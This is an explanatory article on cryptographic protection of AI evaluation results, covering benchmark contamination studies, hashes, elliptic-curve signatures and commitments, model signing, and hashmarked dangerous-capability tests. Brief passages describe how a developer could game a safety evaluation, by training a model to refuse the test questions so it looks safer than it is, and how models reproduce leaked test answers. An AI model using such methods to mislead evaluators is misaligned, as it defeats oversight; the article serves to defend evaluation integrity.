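# Cryptographic Safeguards for Sharing AI Evaluation Results

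## What evaluation results contain and what sharing them puts at risk

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models. Outside evaluators also test them, including government bodies like the UK AI Security Institute, non-profits like METR, and university groups. Many evaluations are benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule) that measure ordinary skill at mathematics or programming. Others test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a network. An evaluation result is anything such a test produces, including scores, transcripts, graders' notes and written findings.

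Developers, evaluators and governments all have reasons to share these results, but each also has information to hide from the others. Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping information secret and proving where it came from, offers ways to share some information while hiding the rest. Some of these methods are old and need little computation, while others are slow and have barely been used outside research.

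### One exchange

In a hypothetical but realistic case, a government institute has written 200 questions about biological weapons, with a reference answer to each. A developer has trained a new model and guards its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A minister's office wants to know what share of the questions the model answers correctly, and to be able to trust that figure. At least six things in this exchange may need protection.

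| Item | Holder | Secret from | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Institute | Developer, public | The developer could train on them; they also point to the steps a weapon-maker finds hard |
| Reference answers | Institute | Nearly everyone | Correct instructions, all in one file |
| Weights | Developer | Institute, rivals, thieves, foreign states | A copy runs for anyone, without the developer's controls |
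| Transcripts | Whoever runs the test | Public, and partly each side | They contain the questions and, where the model succeeds, usable answers |
| Score | Whoever runs the test | Rivals, sometimes the public | Commercial harm; a high score marks out a model worth stealing |
| Finding | Institute | Public, at least until a fix exists | Knowing which kind of request works is half of the misuse |

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) also lists the developer's architecture, training methods, datasets and safeguards, and the evaluator's methods and metrics. It includes the exact version of the model under test, which a developer might prefer to keep vague. The evaluator needs this information because otherwise the developer could submit one version for testing and sell another.

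### Why neither side can simply hand its half over

The easy way to run the test is through the developer's application programming interface (API), which customers' programs use to send text to a model and get text back. But the developer's servers must decrypt the questions for the model to read them, and the institute then has to trust the developer's word that nobody keeps a copy. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise to store nothing, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the promise covers outside evaluations or whether anyone could check it. Because of this risk, the makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark did not test OpenAI's o3 model on their fully private questions. They used a "semi-private" set, which they describe as at risk of leaking.

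If the developer instead sends its weights to the institute, the questions stay private, but the developer's most valuable asset is now on someone else's computers, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. In *Double Blind Evals*, a paper from Google, the non-profit OpenMined and several evaluation bodies, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) call the problem trivial for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test in private. For proprietary models, they know of no outside evaluator that has received unprotected frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret. Some evaluators get weights for other work, such as studying a model's internal activations, but they tend to have close ties to the developer.

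Bucknall and colleagues use sets to define the mutual confidentiality problem, which they call mutual privacy. Let I_M be everything the model owner knows and I_E everything the evaluator knows. Each wants to keep part of what it knows from the other, P_M within I_M for the owner and P_E within I_E for the evaluator. The evaluator also requires a set R_E from I_M, and the owner requires a set R_M from I_E. A privacy problem exists if either P_M ∩ R_E or P_E ∩ R_M is non-empty, and it is mutual if both are.

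In the biology case, the first overlap includes the weights, or at least fuller access to the model than an API gives. The second is less obvious, since the developer doesn't need to read the questions. It needs assurance that the institute is staying within agreed bounds and protecting whatever access it has. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the institute's work, which reveals the questions. Whether the questions can stay private therefore depends largely on whether the developer can get that assurance without watching.

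Bucknall and colleagues find that most proposals for secure outside testing have protected only the developer. They argue that the evaluator's secrets matter as much, and use Volkswagen as an analogy. Its cars had software that detected the US emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed and other signs, and let the emission controls work properly only during the test. An AI developer would hardly need detection software, since it usually knows when a test is under way and controls the model throughout.

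Training a model on the questions and answers from a dangerous-capability evaluation would raise its score and make it look more dangerous than it is. Training it to refuse those particular questions would make it look safer than it is.

### What happens when questions leak

Benchmark contamination, the leak of test questions or answers into a model's training data, is the best-documented of these harms. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment on four base models, which have been trained but not yet tuned into assistants. The experimenters gave each model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote more questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. One reproduced a misspelling ("examble") from the original. A question counted as leaked only if its full text, any options and the reference answer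 all matched.

For Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA leaked in this way. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% and 0%. When the experimenters marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. This correction lowers its HumanEval score from 100 to under 4, but the model could presumably have solved some of those problems unaided, so 68.55 is better read as a lower bound than as the true score.

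Grading rules can leak as well. The same paper describes a task to write a four-part harmonisation in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro gave four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden grading test. While solving tasks normally, it stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so on one.

Leading commercial models have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a widely used set of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. OpenAI now wants more privately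 written benchmarks.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured how much a leak raises a model's score, which detecting the leak does not reveal. The test used 2,048 sets of small programming tasks, and the right choice in each task depended on an arbitrary fact that could not be worked out from the task itself. Singh trained two versions of each of two models and gave each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, so that every task was tested on one version that had seen its fact and one that had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task, and the gain persisted after rewording.

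In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite about rewording. They trained small models, of up to 344 million parameters, on text that included copies of a test set of competition mathematics. Scores jumped at around 100 copies, but fell to the level of uncontaminated models when the researchers rephrased the problems or changed the numbers. The two results are probably compatible, because the small models had memorised strings of text, which no longer match after rewording, while Singh's had learned a fact that holds however the question is phrased. An evaluator who wants to reuse a leaked test by rewording it can't know in advance whether a model has memorised the text or learned the underlying fact.

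Filtering the training data works badly too. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found at least 49.5% of one logic benchmark's test set word for word in the published training data of the Olmo 3 model, an error that Olmo's makers have since fixed. The data also contained reworded versions of 76% of the problems in one programming benchmark and all of those in another, and no single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches. Encrypting a question can't prevent this kind of contamination if near-copies of it already circulate on the web.

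Still, preventing contamination seems better than dealing with it afterward. *M-GATE* (2026), which introduces a multilingual benchmark with a private test set, argues that testers can sometimes detect contamination but cannot undo it. However, none of these studies traces a leak to questions that an evaluator sent through a developer's API, which is the kind of leak the institute fears, and most of the benchmarks were already public. The argument against API testing rests on the opportunity for such a leak and the harm it would do.

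When evaluators keep a test secret, outsiders can't judge its quality and developers can't help improve it. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who read the report of an outside audit and realised they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators, matching the degree of secrecy to the sensitivity of the subject, and giving evaluators more access so that they need less help. The concern about quality is still serious, because errors in a secret biology test could go uncorrected for years. Even in SWE-bench Verified, where three experts had checked every problem before release, OpenAI found faulty tests or descriptions in 59.4% of the 138 problems it reviewed, all of which its o3 model had often failed.

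### Four aims

Keeping secrets is only part of what the three parties want. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, sort the technical safeguards under five headings: input privacy, output privacy, input verification, output verification and flow governance (roughly, who decides where the information goes). Trask and colleagues make a coarser split between privacy and "veracity", meaning that a computer really ran the program its user requested. For the biology test it comes down to four aims:

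- Confidentiality: the developer does not learn the questions and the institute does not get a copy of the weights.
- Proof of origin: the minister's office can tell that the score came from the institute and that nobody altered it on the way.
- Proof of correct computation: the score is what this model got on these questions, and nobody swapped in a weaker model, dropped awkward questions or made the number up.
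- Limits on what the output reveals: the released result does not give away the secrets behind it.

Total scores reveal far less than a score for each question, but they can still show whether the model got a particular question right, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the institute reports 122 correct out of 200, then withdraws one question and reports 121 out of 199. The difference shows that the model got the withdrawn question right.

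Encrypting the results file and e-mailing it meets only the first aim, and only until the recipient opens it. After that, the recipient can copy the file, forward it or train on it. Encryption also doesn't show whether the scores are real. Data is similarly exposed whenever someone else's computer has to process it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada notes that cloud customers' data should be encrypted in transit and in storage, but that it is not encrypted during processing, when the provider can access it.

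### Hashes, keys and hard problems

Two basic tools cover more of the four aims than encryption alone. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse or forge. The common function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. The institute can therefore publish the hash of its 200 questions before the test, and an auditor who sees the questions later can recompute it to confirm that they are the same 200. However, anyone who can guess the input can hash the guess and compare, which is a serious weakness when the secret is a one-word answer.

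The other tool is public-key cryptography, which gives each party two linked numbers: a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. Only the institute's private key can decrypt a message encrypted with its public key. The institute can also sign a result by combining its private key with the result's hash to produce a short value called a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the key's owner issued the result and that it has not changed since. They also need to know whose public key it is, so a trusted body issues a certificate to confirm who holds the key. In the system that Trask and colleagues built, that body is a chip manufacturer, which certifies keys derived from secret numbers inside its processors.

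Only the difficulty of reversing a calculation stops people from computing a private key from the public one. In RSA, one of the oldest public-key methods, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can split that product back into the two primes can work out the private key. Splitting 3,233 into 53 and 61 takes a few minutes by hand. No publicly known method could split the 617-digit products in common use in any useful time on today's computers, but nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist.

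*Next steps in preparing for post-quantum cryptography*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that most of the traditional public-key algorithms in use would be vulnerable to a large, general-purpose quantum computer, if one is ever built. This matters for biology results because an eavesdropper could store an encrypted file now and decrypt it decades later, when a weapon recipe in it may still work. Post-quantum cryptography is designed to resist such a computer and rests on different mathematical problems. The NCSC notes that researchers have studied post-quantum cryptography intensively since at least the mid-2000s.

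### Traditional and advanced cryptography

In spring 2025 the NCSC published a white paper on advanced cryptography, which it defines as "cryptographic techniques for processing encrypted ..." that do more than traditional encryption and authentication. These techniques include homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data; zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else; and secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint answer without showing one another their inputs.

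In *NCSC Guidance on "Advanced Cryptography"*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) highlights the NCSC white paper's advice to "start with a clear articulation of the problem" and let that guide the solution, instead of choosing a technique and looking for somewhere to use it. The white paper also advises users not to design or implement their own cryptography, and warns that subtle mistakes can create serious vulnerabilities even in applications built on someone else's library. It lists drawbacks of the advanced methods, including immature software, heavy computation, slow responses and new routes for attackers. It concludes that many data-processing problems have a traditional solution that will usually be simpler, cheaper and more mature.

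That advice meets many of the biology test's needs. A signature gives the minister's office proof of origin, ordinary encryption protects the file in transit, and a published hash exposes any later change to the questions. But none of these lets a model answer questions that its owner cannot read, or proves to an outsider that a score is correct without revealing the questions and the weights. Those two tasks require advanced cryptography, an enclave (a part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot access) or an intermediary whom both sides trust to see everything.

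## Signing, encrypting and committing to a result with elliptic curves

In the biology case, suppose the developer's laboratory has also run its own test and wants to send the institute a report with a score of 122 out of 200. Nobody should be able to read the report on the way, and the institute must be able to tell that it came from the laboratory. The developer may also want to commit publicly to the score some weeks before revealing it. Elliptic curve cryptography does all of this with one basic operation, adding points on a curve.

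### Adding points

An elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) satisfying an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, plus one extra point, O, that acts as zero in addition. The straight line through two points meets the curve at a third point, whose reflection in the x-axis is their sum. When a point is added to itself, the line is the tangent at that point. If the line is vertical, the sum is O.

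Cryptographers keep this rule but use only whole numbers, and after each step they keep only the remainder on division by a prime p. There is then no smooth curve to draw, so they work from formulas. A handout, Columbia University's *Elliptic Curve Cryptography (ECC)*, gives the sum of (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) as

x₃ = m² − x₁ − x₂ and y₃ = m(x₁ − x₃) − y₁,

where m is the slope of the line: (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) for two different points, and (3x₁² + a)/(2y₁) for a point added to itself. Dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse. Modulo 17, the inverse of 2 is 9, because 2 × 9 = 18 leaves a remainder of 1.

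A toy example is the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with the starting point G = (5, 1). To double G, we first find the slope m = (3 × 25 + 2)/2 = 77/2. Modulo 17, 77 is 9, and dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18 leaves 1. So m = 9 × 9 = 81, which leaves 13. Then x₃ = 13² − 2 × 5 = 159, which leaves 6, and y₃ = 13 × (5 − 6) − 1 = −14, which leaves 3, so 2G = (6, 3). Adding G repeatedly gives every other point on the curve.

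| k | kG | k | kG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1) | 10 | (7, 11) |
| 2 | (6, 3) | 11 | (13, 10) |
| 3 | (10, 6) | 12 | (0, 11) |
| 4 | (3, 1) | 13 | (16, 4) |
| 5 | (9, 16) | 14 | (9, 1) |
| 6 | (16, 13) | 15 | (3, 16) |
| 7 | (0, 6) | 16 | (10, 11) |
| 8 | (13, 7) | 17 | (6, 14) |
| 9 | (7, 6) | 18 | (5, 16) |

The next step, 19G, is O, and then the cycle repeats. The curve therefore has 19 points, counting O, and multipliers work modulo 19, so 28G is the same point as 9G.

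Computing kG from k is quick even when k is enormous. For example, doubling G three times gives 2G, 4G and 8G, and adding 8G + 4G + G gives 13G. That takes five operations, whereas adding G repeatedly takes twelve. A 256-bit k needs at most 255 doublings and 255 additions.

Going backward means finding k from G and kG, which is the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem. On the toy curve, anyone can look up k in the table. An attacker can also store only the first five multiples of G and subtract 5G from the target until the result is one of them. From (16, 4), one subtraction gives (13, 7), which is not stored, and a second gives (10, 6), which is 3G, so k = 3 + 2 × 5 = 13. On a curve with n points, this shortcut takes roughly √n steps, and on well-chosen curves no publicly known method for ordinary computers does substantially better.

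One widely used curve, P-256, has a prime close to 2²⁵⁶ and a 78-digit number of points. The square root of that number is about 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion computers, each taking a billion steps a second, would need about ten trillion years to take that many steps. As with RSA, nobody has proved that there is no faster method for ordinary computers, and a large quantum computer could use one.

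### Encrypting the report

The laboratory and the institute need a secret key that only they know, and Diffie-Hellman key agreement lets them create one over a line that others can read. With toy numbers it runs like this:

1. The laboratory picks a secret number, 4, and sends 4G = (3, 1). The institute picks 7 and sends 7G = (0, 6).
2. The laboratory multiplies the point it received by 4. The institute multiplies the point it received by 7.
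3. Both arrive at 28G = 9G = (7, 6).

An eavesdropper sees G, (3, 1) and (0, 6). On a real curve, the best publicly known way to compute the shared point from these is to solve the discrete logarithm problem for one of the secret numbers. The laboratory then hashes the shared point into a key for an ordinary cipher such as AES and encrypts the report with that cipher. The amount of curve arithmetic is the same however long the report is.

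The institute doesn't have to be online, because it can publish its point once. For each report, the laboratory can make a fresh secret number, send the matching point with the encrypted file, and delete the number. Someone who later breaks into the laboratory's computers can't recover the key from them, but someone who steals the institute's secret number can still recover it.

With Diffie-Hellman alone, the laboratory cannot tell whose point it has received. An impostor between the laboratory and the institute could send a point to each, agree on a separate key with each, and read everything they send each other. The laboratory therefore has to get the institute's point with a certificate or check it another way.

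### Signing the report

For signatures the laboratory uses a separate private key, d, and publishes X = dG. In the scheme of the German cryptographer Claus Schnorr, it signs in the following steps, here with d = 11 and X = (13, 10):

1. It picks a fresh secret number k, say 3, and computes R = kG = (10, 6).
2. It hashes R together with the report to get a number e. Say that e = 8.
3. It computes s = k + ed = 3 + 88 = 91, which leaves 15 modulo 19. The signature is R and s.

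The institute recomputes e from the report and checks that sG = R + eX, which requires no secret. The left side, 15G, is (3, 16). The right side is (10, 6) + 8X = (10, 6) + (0, 11), which is also (3, 16). The check works because R + eX is kG + edG. If someone changes the score in the report, e changes and the two sides almost certainly no longer match, though on the toy curve they might match by luck.

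Because e is a hash whose input includes R, a forger can't know e until R is fixed, and finding s then requires the private key. If the forger could choose e freely, they could forge a signature by picking any s and setting R = sG − eX.

The laboratory must use a new k for each signature. Suppose it signs a second report with k = 3 again, and that e is now 2, which gives s = 6. Anyone can then subtract one s from the other to get 9 = 6d modulo 19, solve for d = 11, and sign reports in the laboratory's name.

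ECDSA, the most common elliptic curve signature, combines the same quantities in a more complicated formula. The signature is a pair (r, s), where r is the x-coordinate of kG, s = (z + rd)/k, and z is the hash of the report. The verifier computes (z/s)G + (r/s)X and checks that its x-coordinate is r. Reusing k for a different report again exposes the private key. Ed25519, a Schnorr-type signature on another curve, avoids that risk by computing k from the private key and the message instead of drawing it at random.

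A signature doesn't hide the contents of the file it signs. If the file contains only a score out of 200, anyone who has the signature can test all 201 possible scores with the laboratory's public key and find the one that matches. The institute can also show the signature to anyone, which helps it convince the minister's office, though the developer may not want the result shared.

### Committing to a score

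To commit to a score without revealing it, the developer needs a commitment scheme. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper on certifying private models, defines this as an algorithm that takes a message and a random number and returns a value. The scheme must be hiding, meaning that the value reveals nothing about the message, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the value to two different messages.

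The obvious attempt, publishing sG for a score s, is binding but not hiding, because an onlooker can compute all 201 candidates. The Pedersen commitment, which Torben Pedersen described in 1991, adds a random mask:

C = sG + rH.

Here r is a random number from 0 to n − 1, and H is another point on the curve, chosen so that nobody knows the number h for which H = hG. One way to choose H is to hash a public phrase to a point on the curve. The developer publishes C now and reveals s and r later, when anyone can recompute C.

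With toy numbers, let H = (13, 7), the score be 3 and r be 5. Then 3G = (10, 6), 5H = (6, 3), and C = 3G + 5H = (9, 16). C also equals 4G + 12H, and each of the other possible scores has exactly one r that gives (9, 16). Since r was random, C fits all the scores equally well, so even unlimited computing power couldn't recover the score from C.

Yet the developer can't switch from 3 to 4, because it doesn't know that it needs 12. If it knew both ways to open C, it could use 3G + 5H = 4G + 12H to get −1 = 7h modulo 19, hence h = 8, which would solve the discrete logarithm problem for H. The choice of H also matters because a developer that knew h from the start could open its commitment to any score without anyone noticing.

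Two commitments add. If C₁ = s₁G + r₁H and C₂ = s₂G + r₂H, then

C₁ + C₂ = (s₁ + s₂)G + (r₁ + r₂)H,

which is a commitment to the total. A laboratory could commit separately to its scores on biology, chemistry and hacking, then reveal only the sum of the scores and the sum of the masks. Outsiders would add the three points and check the total without learning any of the parts. The laboratory could cheat by committing to a negative score in one part, since −10 is just n − 10 in this arithmetic, so it would also have to prove that each score lies between 0 and the maximum. The same additive property lets a related scheme, elliptic curve ElGamal, total up encrypted scores, and more elaborate commitments on special curves underlie some short zero-knowledge proofs.

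Being able to add commitments also lets a rival cheat. Suppose several developers agree to post commitments first and reveal their scores together. A rival who sees C can post C + G without knowing the score. Once the first developer reveals s and r, the rival reveals s + 1 and r, and wins by a point. To prevent this, each developer has to attach a zero-knowledge proof that it already knows what is in its own commitment. For a single score, it is simpler to hash the developer's name, the score and a long random number together. Nobody can turn that hash into a commitment to a slightly higher score. Pedersen's scheme seems worth the trouble mainly when someone needs to add the results or prove something about them.

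### What evaluators can fix in advance

The hash of a file can replace s, so the institute can commit to its 200 questions in the same way. If it commits before the developer trains the next model, an auditor can later see that the institute didn't pick the questions to make that model look safe or dangerous. Committing to each question separately would let the auditor inspect a sample without seeing the rest.

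*TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, has the benchmark's owner give such a commitment to both auditors and model owners. During the test, the owner must prove that it is using the benchmark it committed to. This generally requires a zero-knowledge proof, but an enclave can instead open the commitment and check that the benchmark matches. Without either check, the commitment shows only that a set of questions existed, and the owner could have run the test on different ones.

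Developers can commit to models too. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* gives the example of an insurance company that passes an audit and might then quietly deploy a different model. A commitment ties the company to the model that passed. In the paper's workflow, the company sees the audit data before it commits, which would leave it free to fit the model to the data. An institute testing for dangerous capabilities would want the developer to commit to a model before seeing the test data.

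A cruder version is to post the secret in encrypted form and release the key later. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten research-level mathematics questions in *First Proof* in early February 2026. They posted the encrypted answers online and promised to release them on 13 February, so that AI systems could attempt the questions in the meantime without finding the answers on the web. They had already tried the questions on commercial models with data sharing turned off, knowing that Google would still keep the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. With some common ciphers, encryption is a weak commitment because a dishonest sender can prepare one file that decrypts to different texts under different keys. Posting a hash of the answers as well would prevent this.

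The largest example so far of committing to sensitive AI findings uses hashes rather than elliptic curves. Anthropic (2026) uses its Claude models to search open-source software for security flaws, and keeps a public ledger of commitments to what they find. On 2 November 2026 the ledger had 7,349 entries. Each is a SHA-3-512 hash of a document that, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), includes the location of the flaw, a technical description and the steps to reproduce it. The public sees only the hash and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the software's maintainers. Anthropic then publishes the severity, and adds the project's name and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. If the finding stays published, anyone can then download the document and recompute the hash. The listed contents don't include a separate random mask, so secrecy depends on the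 document being too detailed to guess.

Two of the ledger's rules address problems that any commitment to a test result will have. Anthropic never removes a hash, and it marks withdrawn entries as withdrawn. Without such a rule, a developer could commit to 50 different scores and open only the convenient one. The mathematics doesn't force anyone to open a commitment, but a permanent public list at least makes the unopened ones visible. The ledger's dates are less reliable. Anthropic takes them from its own records and warns that a date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider checking that a finding existed by a certain day should use the date the hash first appeared in public.

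### Signatures on real models

Companies already sign model files on a large scale. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software on 4 April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the file format on 25 June. The signer hashes every file in the model and signs a list of the hashes, so one signature covers all the files.

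The chipmaker NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. To check a model, the user follows NVIDIA's instructions to download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate from the company's own service, then runs a free tool. Someone who took over that service might be able to replace all three, so the check is more reliable if the user got the certificate earlier or from another source.

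NVIDIA does not name its curve there, and OMS allows several kinds of key. One of them comes from Sigstore, an open-source signing system whose default is ECDSA on P-256 with SHA-256. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes how the security firm helped add other choices, including the larger curves P-384 and P-521 and the Ed25519 scheme. Sigstore's command-line tool can sign any file, so a laboratory could already use it to sign an evaluation report. The tool makes a one-time key pair, obtains a certificate for it, signs the file, and enters the file's hash in a log called Rekor. If the log is public, it gives the report a date independent of the laboratory's records. It also publishes the hash, so a short file with a guessable score would need a random number in it to prevent others from finding the score by hashing their guesses.

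Failures in these systems tend to come from the surrounding software rather than the elliptic curve itself. Trail of Bits recalls that some web token libraries would accept a token as valid if it was marked as unsigned. For this reason, Sigstore takes the algorithm from the verifier's settings and never from the signed data. Anthropic's list of published flaws includes a critical one in the encryption library wolfSSL that allowed universal forgery of ECDSA certificates without requiring the attacker to solve a discrete logarithm.

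Signatures also have to be verified. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers load models, finds that publishers do sign, but that enforcing the check at download is still manual.

### Cost

Mikhaiel and Ghadafi (2026), in *Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains*, timed signatures on an Intel Core i9 laptop in runs of 10,000 simulated transactions. Verifying an ECDSA signature took 32.8 microseconds on secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses, which is the same size as P-256. *Assessing the Impact of Post-Quantum Digital Signature Algorithms on Blockchains* (2025) reports slower times on another laptop, about 26 microseconds to sign and 57 to verify at the lowest of three security levels, and about 175 and 313 at the highest.

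A Pedersen commitment requires two multiplications and an addition, about the same work as checking an ECDSA signature, so it should also take tens of microseconds. On a 256-bit curve, every number takes 32 bytes and a point takes 33, because its x-coordinate and one extra byte are enough to recover y.

| Item | Contents | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | One number | 32 |
| Public key | One point | 33 |
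| ECDSA signature | Two numbers | 64, plus a few for encoding |
| Pedersen commitment | One point | 33 |
| Opening of a commitment | Score and mask | At most 64 |

Nearly all the time needed to sign a model file goes into hashing it. One signed model in NVIDIA's catalogue is 131 gigabytes, and hashing it at a gigabyte a second takes over two minutes, though the signer can hash several files in parallel. For an evaluation report, computing time is no reason to leave out any of these protections.

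### What a valid signature leaves open

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends signing claims about models as well as the model files. In CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), each claim has the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A", and the property can be a benchmark score. A reader who trusts A checks the signature and, if it is valid, believes the claim. If the claim proves false, the reader can trust A less in future.

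That is a deterrent for a body that depends on its reputation, and a signed false score is also evidence that the signer can't easily disown. But the signature would still be valid if the laboratory had never run the test, had run it on a different model, or had left out the questions that went badly. It would also be valid if the issuer had made an honest mistake. For example, OpenAI published attempts at all ten First Proof questions. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company at first thought its answer to the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after seeing the official commentary and other people's analysis.

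Even a true score may not apply to the model that people use. Many users run a compressed copy, often made by a third party, instead of the developer's original weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such copies and found none that recorded everything a verifier would need to recreate the file exactly. Some copies could still be reproduced. After filling in the missing settings for four repositories, Liu and Tsai recreated seven of eight compressed files bit for bit. But whoever makes a copy can tamper with it before signing it, and the signature will still verify. An evaluation report should therefore include the hash of the exact files that the laboratory tested, so that the institute can tell whether it has the same ones. To check the score, the institute would have to run the test again or get evidence about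 the computation.

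## Hashmarks: publishing a test without its answers

Rerunning a test requires its questions and a way to mark the answers. Most benchmark makers publish both, but 200 questions and answers about biological weapons would amount to a handbook. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, also worries that compulsory testing in private would stifle development and erode trust. The paper proposes a compromise called hashmarking, in which the test's makers publish the questions in plain text but only a hash of each answer. A developer can then mark its own model without sending anything to anyone, and a reader who doesn't know the answers can't just look them up.

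### The password analogy

A well-run website stores only a hash of each user's password. At login, it hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the database gets only hashes. A hashmark works the same way, with the reference answer in place of the password and the model's answer in place of the login attempt.

Publishing a hashmark is riskier than storing hashed passwords on a website. The website keeps its hashes private and can lock an account after a few wrong attempts. The publisher of a hashmark gives the hashes to everyone, as if a website's password database had already leaked, so only the difficulty of guessing protects the answers.

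### The protocol

Bricman's protocol involves several experts on a dangerous subject, an auditor who assembles the test, and the developers who use it.

1. Each expert writes questions with answers, hashes each answer together with its question, and sends the auditor the questions and the hashes.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, without the hashes. The expert answers those they are confident about, leaves the rest blank, and hashes the new answers in the same way.
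3. The auditor throws out questions that too few experts answered, then those on which the experts' hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions, each with its hash.
5. A developer puts the questions to its model, hashes each answer exactly as the experts did, and counts the matches.

The auditor never receives a readable answer, but it can still check whether the experts agree, because identical answers to the same question give identical hashes.

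Answers have to match exactly, because "Aspirin", "aspirin" and "acetylsalicylic acid" produce three unrelated hashes. Bricman asks for questions with one narrow, unambiguous answer, such as the standard name of a chemical or its structure in SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of letters. Even SMILES allows several spellings of the same molecule, so ethanol can be CCO or OCC. The protocol has no rule for putting answers into a standard form before hashing. A working hashmark would need one that covers capitals, spaces and punctuation, and probably names the program that puts SMILES strings into standard order.

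The experts' second round would catch some of these problems, since a question whose answer has several spellings will tend to produce hashes that don't match and be removed. But this filter favours answers that several experts know independently, while Bricman also wants answers to be obscure.

A wrong answer in the key would be very hard to find, because a developer whose model gives the right answer sees only a mismatch and can't tell whether the model, the spelling or the key is at fault. This is a serious drawback, since OpenAI found many faulty problems in a public benchmark that experts had checked. Spelling mismatches also make a model look less capable than it is, and for such a test, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it.

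### Salts and slow hashes

An attacker who downloads a hashmark can hash one candidate answer after another until one matches. Trying every possible string of characters is a brute-force attack, and trying a prepared list, such as the names of common chemicals, is a dictionary attack. The attacker could also hash the whole list once, store the results, and check the hashed answers in every hashmark against them. Rainbow tables store such results compactly.

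A salt, which is a string added to the input before hashing, defeats these stored tables because the same answer gives a different hash when the salt is different. Hashmarking uses the question as the salt. If "aspirin" is the answer to two questions, the two hashes differ, and an attacker has to work through the list again for each question. The salt doesn't slow an attack on a single question, because the attacker can read it. A hashmark can't use a secret random number, as a commitment to a score does, because every developer has to be able to compute the hash.

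The other defence is to make each guess take more time and memory. A modern graphics card can compute billions of ordinary SHA-256 hashes a second, enough to test a million candidates in under a millisecond. Password systems therefore use deliberately slow functions such as bcrypt, scrypt and Argon2. Argon2 fills a block of memory and passes over it repeatedly, and the user chooses the size of the block and the number of passes. The memory requirement limits how many guesses an attacker can run at once, because specialised chips can do many calculations in parallel but have to share a limited amount of memory.

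Bricman suggests a version called Argon2id with 128 passes over 100 mebibytes of memory, and estimates that each hash takes about a minute on one core of a consumer processor. That is too long for website users to wait, but a developer could mark 200 answers in about 200 minutes.

### What guessing costs

The time an attack takes is the number of plausible answers multiplied by the time per hash. A million candidates at one second each take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days on one core. The table gives the time to try every candidate for one question. An attacker who tries them in random order needs half that time on average.

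| Plausible answers | At one second per hash | At one minute per hash |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (multiple choice) | 4 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 17 hours |
| 1 million | 11.6 days | 1.9 years |
| 1 billion | 32 years | 1,900 years |

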